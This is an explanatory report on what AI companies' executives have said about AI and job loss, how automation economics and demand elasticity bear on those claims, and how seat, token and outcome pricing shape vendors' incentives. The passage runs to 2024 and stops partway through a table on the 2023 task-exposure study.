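# What Big Tech companies have said about AI and job loss, and how their revenue shapes it

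## The companies, their job forecasts and the economics of automation

The companies that build and sell artificial intelligence (AI) are among the most quoted forecasters of its effect on jobs. Since 2016 their chief executives have promised new jobs and predicted mass unemployment among office workers, and several have switched from one position to the other within a year. These companies know the technology well and see new models before anyone else, but how they charge for AI may influence what they say about the people it could replace.

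Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the clearest case of an executive changing his message on AI and jobs. In May 2025, he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. A year later, on stage in New York with Jamie Dimon of the bank JPMorgan Chase, he talked about people becoming ten times as productive. He argued that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining tenth "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, suggested that either new evidence had changed Amodei's mind or gloom had become too damaging, socially and politically. The Next Web's *Big Tech spent two years warning AI would take your job* described a similar turn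 among other executives and pointed to the share sales that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing.

Amodei's 2025 forecast and 2026 remark do not necessarily contradict each other. The forecast is about how many people have jobs, and the remark is about how much each worker produces. Both can come true. If one lawyer with AI does the work of ten, that lawyer is ten times as productive, and the other nine may lose their jobs. Whether they do depends mostly on how much more legal work clients buy once it is cheap.

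### What the companies sell

The nine companies that appear most often in this history fall into three groups based on their products. AI labs train leading AI models and sell access to them. Software vendors sell business software, such as office suites and customer databases. Cloud and chip suppliers rent out or sell the computing power that the other two groups depend on.

| Company | Group | What puts it there |
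|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI lab | ChatGPT and the models behind it |
| Anthropic | AI lab | Claude |
| Google | All three | Gemini models; Workspace office software; Google Cloud and its own AI chips |
| Microsoft | Software vendor, cloud supplier | Office and the Copilot assistant; Azure |
| IBM | Software vendor, cloud supplier | Business software and consulting; IBM Cloud |
| Salesforce | Software vendor | Software for managing sales and customer service |
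| Amazon | Cloud and chip supplier | Amazon Web Services and its own AI chips |
| Nvidia | Chip supplier | Processors for training and running AI models |
| Meta | AI lab, loosely | Its own models, though advertisers provide nearly all its revenue |

Only Google fits clearly into all three groups. Shareholdings also link the groups, since Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. The grouping matters because a company that charges for each employee who uses its software loses revenue when its customers cut staff, while a company that charges for the AI itself may gain.

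### Four claims that sound alike

An executive who says that AI will take jobs may be making any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The narrowest claim is that AI can do a particular task. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta would probably have an AI that year that could write code like a mid-level engineer. Other claims concern jobs at a single firm. In May 2025, Axios listed several companies' job cuts, including 6,000 at Microsoft, about 3% of its staff, and 500 at the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, which cited AI. The cuts are documented, but the explanation for them usually comes from the company itself. According to The Next Web, Zuckerberg attributed Meta's cuts to capital spending, not to AI making staff more productive.

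A claim about an occupation covers every employer. Amodei's "half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" is a claim of this kind, although it covers entry-level jobs in many occupations. An occupation can shrink without layoffs if employers stop replacing people who leave, and it can grow while some firms cut jobs. The broadest claims are about overall unemployment, such as Amodei's forecast of 10% to 20%. That figure depends on how many displaced workers find other jobs and how many give up looking, because the official rate doesn't count people who have stopped looking.

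History gives little support for inferring the third claim from the first. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) followed the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, that disappeared largely because of automation. Over the same period, machines took over tasks in many of the others.

Much of the confusion comes from the word "exposure", which means the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do, or that researchers observe it doing. The best-known estimate comes from a 2023 study, *GPTs are GPTs*, by a team that included OpenAI staff. According to Imas in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the study found that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of US workers, and at least half of the tasks of roughly 19%. A task counted as directly exposed if the technology could halve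 the time a person needs for it, so the person would still do the work, but faster. Anthropic (2026) proposed a narrower measure, "observed exposure", which covers tasks that a model could in theory speed up and that already show automated use in professional settings.

Neither measure forecasts employment, because the tasks in a job depend on one another. Imas contrasts a management consultant, whose exposure score is high, with a long-haul truck driver, whose score is low. The consultant's job mixes research, analysis, slides and client meetings, so software that drafts the slides frees time for the meetings and may make the consultant more valuable. The driver's job is mostly driving, so it disappears once a truck can drive itself, which also gives the haulage company a much stronger reason to pay for the technology. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, a response to Amodei's remark, adds that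 pay and employment can move in opposite directions. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the exceptions and client problems remain. Fewer people can do that work, and those who can may earn more.

### How automation removes work and how work comes back

Most of this debate uses the framework in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), often without naming it. The paper treats production as a range of tasks. Making a shirt, for example, takes design, spinning, weaving, accounting and sales. A firm gives each task either to people or to capital, meaning machines and software. Automation shifts some tasks from people to capital. Innovation also adds new tasks in which people have the advantage.

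They track the wage bill, the total that employers pay for labour, which equals the value of output multiplied by labour's share of it. Automation affects both. The displacement effect always lowers labour's share, because capital takes over some of the work. The productivity effect raises output by making production cheaper, which increases demand for people in the remaining tasks. Either effect can be larger. New tasks have a reinstatement effect, which raises labour's share and always raises demand for labour. Spending can also move between industries, which helps workers if the growing industries use more labour than the shrinking ones. In US farming, labour's share fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870 as horse-drawn machines spread. Total demand for labour still rose, because activity moved into industry, where labour's share was higher and increasing.

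Counterintuitively, mediocre technologies are more dangerous to workers in this model than very good ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these technologies "so-so" because they are good enough to replace a person but not good enough to make the product much cheaper or better. Their example in 2019 was automated customer service. AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out multi-step work, have improved a great deal since then, and by the same reasoning this should enlarge the productivity effect.

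Their figures for the United States show that the balance has shifted before. From 1947 to 1987 displacement lowered labour demand by 0.48% a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017 displacement lowered it by 0.70% a year and reinstatement raised it by only 0.35%, and growth in the wage bill per person fell from 2.5% to 1.33% a year. The displacement and reinstatement estimates are inferred from changes in labour's share that factor prices cannot explain, not from counts of tasks. The wage bill combines pay and employment, and the model does not separate them. Google, Microsoft and IBM were among the funders of the research, but it still reached conclusions unwelcome to sellers of automation.

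### How much more customers must buy

If AI takes over a share *a* of the work in each unit of an industry's output, each unit needs only 1 − *a* as much human work. The industry must then produce 1/(1 − *a*) times as much as before to keep the same number of people employed. That is five times as much if 80% of the work is automated, and ten times as much if 90% is.

Customers will buy more only if the price falls. Let AI do its share at a fraction *c* of the human cost. The cost of a unit then drops from 1 to (1 − *a*) + *ac*. With 80% of the work automated and AI at a tenth of the human cost, this comes to 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28. Demand elasticity is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. If it has a constant value ε, a price of 0.28 multiplies sales by 0.28 to the power −ε. Setting that equal to five gives

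ε = ln 5 / ln(1/0.28) ≈ 1.26.

If AI is free and automates 90% of the work, the cost falls to a tenth of its original level, and sales must rise tenfold to keep the same number of jobs. This requires a price elasticity of demand of exactly 1. The threshold is the same at any level of automation if AI is free, because the price falls in step with the need for labour. Bessen derives the same threshold for technical progress in general, which adds jobs in the industry when the elasticity is above 1 and removes them when it is below 1. The threshold is higher if AI costs money.

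| Share of work automated | AI is free | AI costs a tenth as much as people | AI costs half as much as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.16 | 2.41 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 1.26 | 3.15 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 1.39 | 3.85 |

The right-hand column shows the effect of a so-so technology. If AI merely halves the cost of the work it takes over, demand must be extremely responsive to price for headcount to hold steady.

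The Jevons paradox, which Amodei invoked in May 2026, is the idea that making something cheaper to produce can raise the total resources spent on it. In 1865 the British economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives two conditions for applying the idea to jobs: demand must respond strongly to price, and technology must not substitute too easily for the people doing the work. The 80% case shows why the second condition matters. With AI at a tenth of the human cost and an elasticity of 1.1, customers spend about 14% more on the service than before, so the paradox holds for total spending. But employment falls by about 19%, because roughly 29% of the spending now goes to whoever supplies the AI.

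The calculation assumes that firms pass the whole saving on to customers and that human labour is the only input besides AI. Relaxing either assumption tends to make matters worse for workers. If firms keep half the saving, the price in the 80% case falls only to 0.64, and the required elasticity rises from 1.26 to about 3.6. The result is the same if wages make up only half of a firm's costs.

Historical evidence most clearly contradicts the third assumption, that elasticity stays constant. Bessen roughly estimated that the elasticity of demand fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. When cloth was expensive, most people could not afford to use it for everything they wanted, so each price cut led them to buy it for new uses. Over the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton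 textiles rose almost thirtyfold while consumption rose a hundredfold, so employment grew. Once most wants were met, lower prices increased sales only slightly, and the mills cut jobs.

Bank tellers may have followed a similar path in a few decades. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2016) noted that teller numbers had grown after cash machines spread, because branches became cheaper and banks opened more. Fortune (2026) later used tellers as a counterexample because the growth had not lasted. For office work, it is unclear whether clients have a large unmet demand for legal memos and financial models, as people once had for cloth, or already buy about as many as they want. Nobody has a good estimate of that demand, so an executive who cites Jevons is in effect guessing that it is large.

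### Speed, lost customers and new work

Amodei qualified the optimistic version by warning that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that a system under unusual strain may behave strangely. Economists disagree about whether speed matters in itself. Bessen argues that it doesn't, because faster progress creates jobs faster if demand is elastic and people still do part of the work. But Bessen's model assumes that prices and sales adjust at once, which leaves out the delays that could make speed a problem. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) let existing products take time to expand. In their simulation, a sudden gain in AI efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6% immediately, while the same gain spread over seven years cuts them by only a quarter of a percent. Esposito and Zhang both work at micro1, a company that recruits people to train AI models, so they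 too have a commercial interest in the subject.

Friction in hiring has a similar effect. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can fill positions with people or with AI. At an elasticity of 1.5, above the 1.26 threshold, unemployment still rose by 7.2 percentage points, and more of the loss came from reduced hiring than from layoffs. At an elasticity of 4, it rose by 0.7 points. AI ended up with about a third of the work in both cases, and the difference was whether firms could grow enough to keep their human staff as well.

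The threshold also assumes that automation doesn't change customers' incomes, which is reasonable when it affects one industry but much less so when it affects half of all entry-level office jobs. Workers who lose their pay buy less from other firms, so in the model of *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), each firm automates more than is good for firms as a group. Spending by the owners of capital and falling wages reduce the problem in the model but don't eliminate it.

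New kinds of work counteract job losses, but the elasticity of demand for an existing product can't capture them. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate that about six in ten American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Payroll statistics record cuts at established firms promptly and hiring at young firms late, so Esposito and Zhang expect the figures to overstate displacement for years, even if new work eventually makes up for the lost jobs.

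## How pricing ties a vendor's revenue to its customers' headcount

If AI takes over part of an industry's work, staff keep their jobs only if the industry's customers buy enough extra output. That growth also matters to the companies that sell the industry software and AI, but how much depends on what they charge for. Business software companies have mostly charged for each person who uses the product. Companies that sell AI more often charge by usage or, since 2023, for each task the AI finishes.

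### Three ways to charge

Under per-seat pricing, a vendor charges a fixed fee for each person allowed to use the software. Under usage pricing, it charges for the amount of AI consumed, measured in tokens (units of text, each roughly a short word or part of one) or in credits that stand for tokens. Under outcome pricing, it charges for each finished result, such as a resolved customer query.

Take a customer service department that receives *Q* queries a month, where one person can handle *q* of them. If AI resolves a share *a* of the queries, the department needs (1 − *a*)*Q*/*q* people for the rest. The vendor's monthly revenue is then:

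- **Seats:** *s* × (1 − *a*)*Q*/*q*, where *s* is the monthly fee per seat
- **Usage:** *k* × *t* × *aQ*, where *t* is the number of tokens the AI needs for a query and *k* is the price of one token
- **Outcomes:** *f* × *aQ*, where *f* is the fee for a resolved query

More automation, meaning a higher *a*, lowers seat revenue and raises the other two. More queries raise all three.

Under per-seat pricing, the vendor bears the cost of heavy use because the fee stays the same however much each person uses the product. This hardly matters for ordinary software. In 2023 Eoghan McCabe, chief executive of the customer service software company Intercom, told Asplund in *Eoghan McCabe & Des Traynor, CEO and CSO of Intercom* that help desks can charge by the seat because each login costs so little to serve. Each AI answer, however, adds a significant cost. According to Activant's *The Digital Payroll*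 (2026), the coding assistant Cursor gave up flat $20 seats after its heaviest users ran up large bills for AI models.

Usage pricing moves that cost to the customer, who also pays when the AI fails. Bills become hard to predict. Activant, an investment firm, cites a survey by the software company Zylo in which four in five IT leaders reported unexpected charges from this kind of pricing. Activant backed the billing company Metronome, so it has an interest in vendors finding pricing difficult.

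Under outcome pricing, a customer with more queries pays for more results, but the vendor pays to run every attempt, including the failures. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that handles 10,000 conversations a month at a cost of ten cents each and charges $0.99 for each one it resolves. If it resolves 40% of them, the vendor's gross profit is $2,960. If it resolves 25%, the vendor still spends $1,000 to run the agent, but gross profit falls to $1,475. The vendor also keeps the saving when its AI becomes cheaper to run, since the fee doesn't change. Activant reports that Parloa, which sells AI agents for customer service, objects to outcome pricing for this reason.

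### A support department of 1,000 people

The example below follows one employer and the vendors that supply it. Most of the inputs are assumptions, chosen to be simple.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff at the start | 1,000 | Assumed |
| Seat fee | $100 per person per month | Assumed |
| Queries one person can handle | 300 per month | Assumed |
| Share of queries AI resolves | 80% | Assumed |
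| Outcome fee | $0.99 per resolved query | Intercom's list price |
| Tokens per query | 50,000 | Assumed |
| Token price | $5 per million | Assumed |
| Wage | $4,000 per month | Assumed |

The seat fee matches the $1,200 a year that Activant uses for a typical seat. The 80% is optimistic for an average customer, since Fin, Intercom's AI agent for customer service, resolved 67% of conversations on average in March 2026, according to Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026).

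Before automation, the department answers 300,000 queries a month and the software vendor collects $100,000 in seat fees. Once AI resolves 80% of the queries, the remaining 60,000 are enough work for 200 people. If the employer cuts the other 800 jobs, seat revenue falls to $20,000.

The AI now resolves 240,000 queries a month. A vendor that charges $0.99 per resolved query would earn $237,600. At 50,000 tokens each, the queries use 12 billion tokens, and a customer billed by the token would pay $60,000 for them. Two companies can earn from the same query. An outcome vendor that buys its AI from an AI lab at that token price would pay the lab $60,000 of its $237,600.

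An established software vendor is likely to keep selling seats and charge for AI on top. If it charges by the token, its total comes to $80,000, which is $20,000 less than before automation. Every query that moves from a person to the AI costs this vendor *s*/*q* in seat fees, or $100 divided by 300, about 33 cents. Its AI has to earn at least that much per query to make up the loss. At $5 per million tokens, this takes about 67,000 tokens per query:

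*t* = *s*/(*qk*) = 100/(300 × 0.000005) ≈ 66,667.

The threshold is the same whether AI resolves 10% of queries or 80%, because the share automated cancels out. An outcome fee of $0.99 is about three times what the vendor needs.

The threshold is more sensitive to the other assumptions. An interviewer on The GTMnow Podcast, talking to an Intercom executive, equated a million queries a week with the work of about 6,500 people. That is roughly 670 queries per person per month, more than twice the assumed 300. At that pace, seat fees come to 15 cents per query and the threshold drops to 30,000 tokens, so the vendor in the example would come out ahead. Charging for failed attempts also helps the vendor. If the AI attempts all 300,000 queries and the customer pays for each attempt, the threshold is about 53,000 tokens.

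AI products have lower profit margins than traditional software, so a vendor needs more AI revenue than the seat revenue it lost to earn the same profit. Activant puts gross margins at about 80% for traditional software and 50% to 70% for products built around AI. At 80%, the $80,000 of lost seat revenue was worth $64,000 in gross profit. Recovering that at a 60% margin takes about $107,000 of AI revenue, or 89,000 tokens per query. If token prices fall, the AI has to use more tokens per query to bring in the same revenue. In *The Customer Service Revolution*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Intercom's chief AI officer, Fergal Reid, said the price per token had fallen a lot, but Fin was using more tokens because it was answering harder questions.

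### Seat fees against wages

These sums are small compared with the $3.2 million a month (800 × $4,000) that the employer saves in wages. The vendor's lost seat revenue equals 2.5% of that saving, the token bill just under 2%, and the outcome fees about 7%. Even after paying $237,600 in outcome fees, the employer is about $3 million a month better off, including what it saves on seats.

In the example, a person's wages come to $13.33 per query, but the costs real employers report vary widely. McCabe said in 2023 that some customers put theirs at $10 to $15 per resolved query. In the 2025 interview, he gave $26 as Intercom's own cost, including offices and benefits. He had also met companies that put theirs as low as $5, though he doubted the lower figures he heard.

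The gap between a 33-cent seat fee and a $13 wage helps explain why investors have become so interested in AI that does the work itself. Activant describes software spending as starting to compete with payroll. But a vendor cannot simply charge most of what a person costs. Intercom's *Pricing AI agents* reports that, in the company's own research, buyers' main reason for getting an AI agent was to cut support costs. They said they preferred to pay per resolution, but would choose a rival charging per conversation if paying per resolution cost 20% more.

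The cost of AI could also rise. Rike and Buchanan cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that resolving a query with generative AI will cost more than $3 by 2030, which is more than it costs with many offshore support workers. The staff in the example, at $13.33 a query, would still cost far more than the AI, but a support centre in a low-wage country might not.

### When queries grow fivefold

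With 80% of the work automated, the formula 1/(1 − *a*) implies that the department must handle five times as many queries, or 1.5 million a month, to keep all 1,000 people busy. The AI would resolve 1.2 million of them and staff would handle the other 300,000, as many as before automation.

| Per month | Before AI | 80% automated, same queries | 80% automated, five times the queries |
|---|---|---|---|
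| Queries | 300,000 | 300,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Support staff | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Wages | $4,000,000 | $800,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Seat revenue | $100,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Token revenue | $0 | $60,000 | $300,000 |
| Outcome revenue | $0 | $237,600 | $1,188,000 |
| Seats plus tokens | $100,000 | $80,000 | $400,000 |
| Seats plus outcomes | $100,000 | $257,600 | $1,288,000 |

A vendor that sells only seats still earns $100,000, though its software now supports five times the work. A vendor that sells only tokens earns $60,000 a month at the old volume of queries, whether the employer dismisses 800 people or moves them to other departments. Customers' job cuts therefore don't reduce a vendor's revenue under usage or outcome pricing. But the vendor earns five times as much if customers' output grows enough to keep everyone employed.

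The employer would need a good reason to grow that much, because its monthly spending on wages, seats and outcome fees would rise 29%, from about $4.1 million before automation to about $5.3 million, for five times the service. The price of AI also affects how likely that growth is. Including the seat, a query costs the employer $13.67 before automation and about $3.53 afterwards with outcome fees, so by the previous section's formula the elasticity needed to keep all staff is about 1.19. With the cheaper token price, it is about 1.05. The formula doesn't fit this case well, since most companies don't charge their customers for asking a question, and the employer decides how much support to offer.

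The evidence that queries grow comes mainly from Intercom. McCabe told Asplund that people ask more questions when a bot is good, so a company whose bot resolves half of them might still need a support team of about the same size. By the formula, queries would have to double for that to happen. According to The Cognitive Revolution, most support teams in 2025 had more work than they could handle, so Fin was letting companies serve more customers and starting to affect hiring plans, but generally not leading to layoffs. Intercom has an interest in that account, and it gave no figures on its customers' headcount.

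### Why Intercom didn't sell Fin by the seat

Intercom launched Fin in 2023 at $1.90 per resolution and soon cut the price to $0.99. In public, the company has mostly explained per-resolution pricing as fair to customers, who pay only when the AI solves the problem. *Pricing AI agents*, published on Intercom's blog in April 2025, gives that explanation and doesn't mention seats.

Its head of pricing, Aisling O'Reilly, gave a second reason in Stripe's interview *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*. Stripe runs Intercom's billing. She said Intercom also made the change to protect its business, because "seats would not be viable". If a customer had 1,000 support employees and Fin worked as well as Intercom expected, those 1,000 seats might become 200, which is the fall from $100,000 to $20,000 in the example above. Seats would then bring in a smaller part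 of Intercom's revenue just as Fin was doing more for the customer.

This is unusually direct evidence that a software vendor expected its product to reduce its customers' headcount and set its prices accordingly. Two years earlier McCabe was less concerned, saying the company might "cannibalize a little bit of our seat business" but not expecting a severe threat to it. O'Reilly also described customers who bought too many seats and too few resolutions, then found within a couple of months that they needed fewer people than they had thought. Intercom let them move the money from seats to resolutions. This fits poorly with the company's claim that Fin mostly helps overstretched teams, though both can be true of different customers.

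When O'Reilly spoke, Intercom still charged by the seat for its main platform, with Fin's fees on top, so its position is closest to the bottom row of the table. With the example's numbers, each extra percentage point of queries that Fin resolves would bring Intercom $2,970 a month in outcome fees and lose it $1,000 in seat fees. Poyar (2025), in *Intercom's decisive bet on AI*, reports that improvements in the resolution rate directly increase revenue, which gives the engineering team a strong reason to keep raising it. McCabe made the same argument against charging per conversation, since a vendor paid for every query has no need to get better at answering them.

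The arrangement was risky at first because Intercom expected each resolution to cost it $1.21, a loss of about 22 cents. On the example's 240,000 queries, it would lose $52,800 a month. McCabe said the product later reached the profit margins of ordinary software, but Rike and Buchanan point out that Intercom has never published its cost per resolution.

"Resolved" also covers more conversations than the word suggests. Stripe's introduction to the interview describes a charge only when the customer confirms that the answer worked. But in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, on Intercom's help pages, Sher writes that a conversation also counts if the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. A frustrated customer who gives up can therefore trigger the $0.99 charge, although Intercom cancels it if that person returns to the same conversation for help. Intercom charges at most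 once per conversation.

In March 2026 Intercom began charging for "outcomes" rather than only resolutions. It now also charges when Fin completes a procedure that the customer has set up to end with a person, such as gathering the details of a disputed payment for an employee to approve. Intercom can therefore earn its fee on work that still needs a human at the end. The company has since renamed itself Fin, and Salesforce (2026) agreed in June to buy it for about $3.6 billion.

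### What each model would lead a vendor to say about jobs

Vendors that care only about revenue would make different public statements under different formulas. This is a prediction about incentives, and an executive may sincerely hold a view that happens to suit the company.

A vendor that charges per seat loses revenue when a customer has fewer employees using its software. If revenue shapes what vendors say, such a vendor should say that AI helps employees do more, that customers will keep or add staff, and that forecasts of mass unemployment are exaggerated. If it accepts that headcount will fall, it should look for other kinds of users to charge for. The Information reported that a Microsoft executive, Rajesh Jha, had suggested selling software subscriptions to customers' AI agents. The vendor could also stop charging per user, as Zendesk did in November 2026 with plans that offer unlimited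 seats. A company that still depended on seats while forecasting the loss of half its customers' office jobs would be strong evidence against this prediction.

A vendor that sells tokens loses no revenue when customers cut staff, so it can forecast job losses without implying a drop in its own sales. Such forecasts may even help it with investors and corporate buyers, since $3.2 million in wages suggests a much bigger market than $100,000 in seat fees. With the public, it has more reason to talk about growth, which increases token sales without making AI sound like a threat. Pricing alone is therefore a poor guide to which message an AI lab will choose. Cloud and chip suppliers are in much the same position, because their sales depend on how much computing AI uses, not on how many people their customers employ.

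If the number of queries is fixed, raising the automated share from 20% to 80% quadruples a token seller's revenue, while going from 80% to 100% adds only 25%. Once AI can do most of a job, nearly all further revenue has to come from customers producing more. An AI lab that sells tokens would therefore be expected to talk less about replacing work and more about expanding it as its models improve. Falling token prices should strengthen this shift, because the lab must then sell more tokens to earn the same amount.

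Outcome pricing makes it easy to compare the AI's fee with an employee's wage. Fin's *Sunday Edition #12* describes customers as paying only when the AI does the job a human agent would do. A vendor that charges this way will probably be more explicit about labour savings when it talks to buyers than vendors that price differently. In public it will probably say that staff will move to harder or more valuable work, since an employer worried about bad publicity may delay buying. A vendor that can also charge when a person finishes the task has less reason to push for full automation.

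Many vendors charge for both seats and AI, and their interest depends on which brings in more per query. In the example, a vendor that earns less than 33 cents from each automated query should talk like a vendor that sells only seats. One that earns more can be open about customers cutting staff without losing revenue overall. A vendor's message should change once its AI revenue per query passes that point, or once it expects to.

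If pricing drives what executives say, a company's message should change when its pricing does, or while it prepares to change it, and companies that charge the same way should say similar things. If an AI lab reversed its position within a year while selling tokens the whole time, the reversal would need another explanation, such as its models automating more work, an approaching share sale or new evidence about jobs.

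## 2016 to 2024: basic income, early forecasts and AI assistants sold by the seat

Sam Altman was predicting that technology would eliminate jobs years before he had any AI to sell. In January 2016 he was running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and had co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory a month earlier. In *Basic Income*, Altman (2016) offered to fund a five-year study of what people do when given enough money to live on, with no conditions. He expected the United States to adopt some version of this "as technology continues to eliminate traditional jobs and massive new wealth gets created". Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* quotes a blunter remark from 2015: "My job is to help people destroy jobs." OpenAI had no customers in either year, so its pricing cannot explain these statements.

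In a second post, *Moving Forward on Basic Income*, Altman (2016) and two colleagues addressed the cost. They argued that technology capable of replacing jobs should also produce abundant resources and make living much cheaper, so a payment that looked unaffordable in 2016 would be affordable by the time people needed it. They did not address who would own those resources, a question Altman took up five years later.

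### What the cash trial found

The main trial ran from November 2020 to October 2023, according to University of Chicago Urban Labs' *OpenResearch Unconditional Income Study (ORUS)* (2024). It paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 randomly chosen people and $50 a month to a control group of 2,000. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and lived in Illinois or Texas. Their average household income was about $29,900, so the larger payments added roughly 40%. The 19th (2024) reported that Altman and OpenAI had together given more than $24 million to the project, although OpenResearch, the organisation behind it, operates independently of both.

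Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that recipients worked somewhat less. OpenResearch's *NBER Working Paper* summarises an earlier version, in which recipients' income excluding the payments was about $1,500 a year lower than the control group's and their labour market participation was 2.0 percentage points lower. A revision in September 2025 raised these estimates to $1,800 and 3.9 points. Recipients worked one to two hours a week less, and their partners cut back by about as much. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 29 cents. Most of the freed time went to leisure, and the researchers found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs.

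Recipients did not leave work in large numbers. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* shows employment rising from 58% to 72% among recipients and from 59% to 74% in the control group, as the economy recovered from the pandemic. Other American trials have had better employment results on average. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) found that the payments raised the share of people with jobs by an average of 0.8 percentage points across 30 randomised pilots. Only four of the 30 paid 500 people or more, so the OpenResearch trial deserves more weight than most.

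The trial measured what people do with extra money when work is available. Altman was originally concerned about a future without available work, which no trial of this kind can reproduce. Participants also knew the payments would stop after three years, which gave them a reason to keep their jobs that a permanent income would not.

### Taxing companies and land

While the trial was under way, Altman proposed a way to pay for something similar nationwide. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, making computing steadily cheaper. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) predicted that AI would bring similar price falls to other goods and services, because labour is a large part of their cost. He expected software to do more and more of people's work and power to shift from labour to capital, and wrote that most people would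 end up worse off unless policy changed.

Altman's remedy was an "American Equity Fund". Companies above a certain value would pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, and owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value in cash. The fund would distribute the proceeds to every adult citizen. He estimated this could provide about $13,500 a year to each of 250 million adults within a decade, slightly more than the $12,000 a year the trial was paying.

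Taxing assets follows from the forecast because taxes on wages raise less if wages shrink as a share of the economy. The rate is steeper than it looks, because if a company issued 2.5% of its shares to the fund every year, its original owners would own about 78% of it after ten years.

OpenAI had been charging for access to its GPT-3 model by the token since 2020, so the forecast posed no threat to its sales. But the tax would also have fallen on OpenAI once it grew large enough, which suggests Altman meant the proposal seriously. OpenAI revived the idea in April 2026 with a proposed "Public Wealth Fund", which would be seeded with donated shares instead of a tax, according to Fortune (2026).

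### Forecasts after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Altman's public remarks over the next year varied with the occasion. In February 2023 he wrote that AI would be the "greatest force for economic empowerment" (Fortune, 2023). In July he told The Atlantic that many people working on AI pretended it would only ever be a supplement, and said, "Jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop." Fortune (2024) compared that remark with the milder view of OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, who expected some jobs to disappear and others to appear.

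Altman gave his fullest account in India in June 2023. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says A.I. tools are 'very good'* (Mollman, 2023) reports him saying that current systems were good at tasks and bad at whole jobs. He said a programmer would manage something like a team of very junior developers, each able to handle one-minute tasks. Some jobs would go, but "new, better jobs" would replace them. Altman also said that if AI made every developer three times as efficient, the world would still want much more software than they could produce, but he offered no evidence that demand was that large. Amodei made the same demand argument three years later.

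These statements are compatible, because an economy can lose many jobs and still gain more than it loses. None of them included a number or a date, so they are much harder to check than Amodei's 2025 forecast.

IBM did estimate how many jobs AI could replace. *IBM's CEO expects A.I. to be so good at back office work* (Ford, 2023) reported on 1 May that the chief executive, Arvind Krishna, planned to suspend or slow hiring in functions such as human resources. About 26,000 people, a tenth of IBM's staff, worked in these roles. Krishna said he "could easily see 30% of that getting replaced by AI and automation" over five years.

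That comes to about 7,800 jobs. The hiring slowdown applied to the 26,000 roles, and 7,800 was an estimate of how many might eventually disappear, but headlines soon described a hiring pause for 7,800 jobs. An IBM spokesman told Bloomberg, in a report carried by the South China Morning Post, that part of any reduction would come from not replacing people who left. Over five years, the reduction would average 6% of the 26,000 roles a year, which ordinary departures could probably cover. CRN's *IBM Explores AI, Automation To Replace Thousands Of Jobs* also reports IBM's statement that it had no "blanket" pause in place.

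Nine days after the interview, *IBM's CEO says its new A.I. tools will be able to do* (Prakash, 2023) reported Krishna's claim that the new tools IBM was promoting could do 30% to 50% of repetitive office work, so IBM's own back office also served as a demonstration for customers. By August, the emphasis had moved to labour shortages. *IBM CEO who plans hiring pause for 7,800 jobs due to A.I* (Confino, 2023) describes Krishna presenting AI as the answer to shrinking workforces in developed countries, an argument that customers can accept without planning any job cuts.

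Elon Musk went furthest, telling the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in London on 2 November 2023 that AI would create a world where "no job is needed" and everyone would receive a "universal high income" (Taylor, 2023, *Elon Musk says AI will create a future*). Musk's lab, xAI, was four months old and had not yet released a product. He gave no date and did not explain who would pay for the income, which Altman's essay had at least tried to do.

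At Davos in January 2024, Mustafa Suleyman said that AI models "are fundamentally labor-replacing tools". He was then running Inflection AI, a small lab. Two months later he joined Microsoft, which sold AI as an assistant for office workers.

### How the 2023 exposure study rated tasks

OpenAI's main research contribution to the debate, *GPTs are GPTs*, came out in March 2023, days after the company released GPT-4. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and one of those three also worked at OpenResearch. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) started with a US government database that lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. They gave each task one of three ratings, depending on what it would take to halve the time the task takes without lowering quality.

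| Rating | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | AI cannot halve the time | Repairing faulty equipment |
| E1 | A chat model alone can halve it | Translating a text |
| E2 | Halving it would take extra software built on the model | Searching an organisation's own documents |

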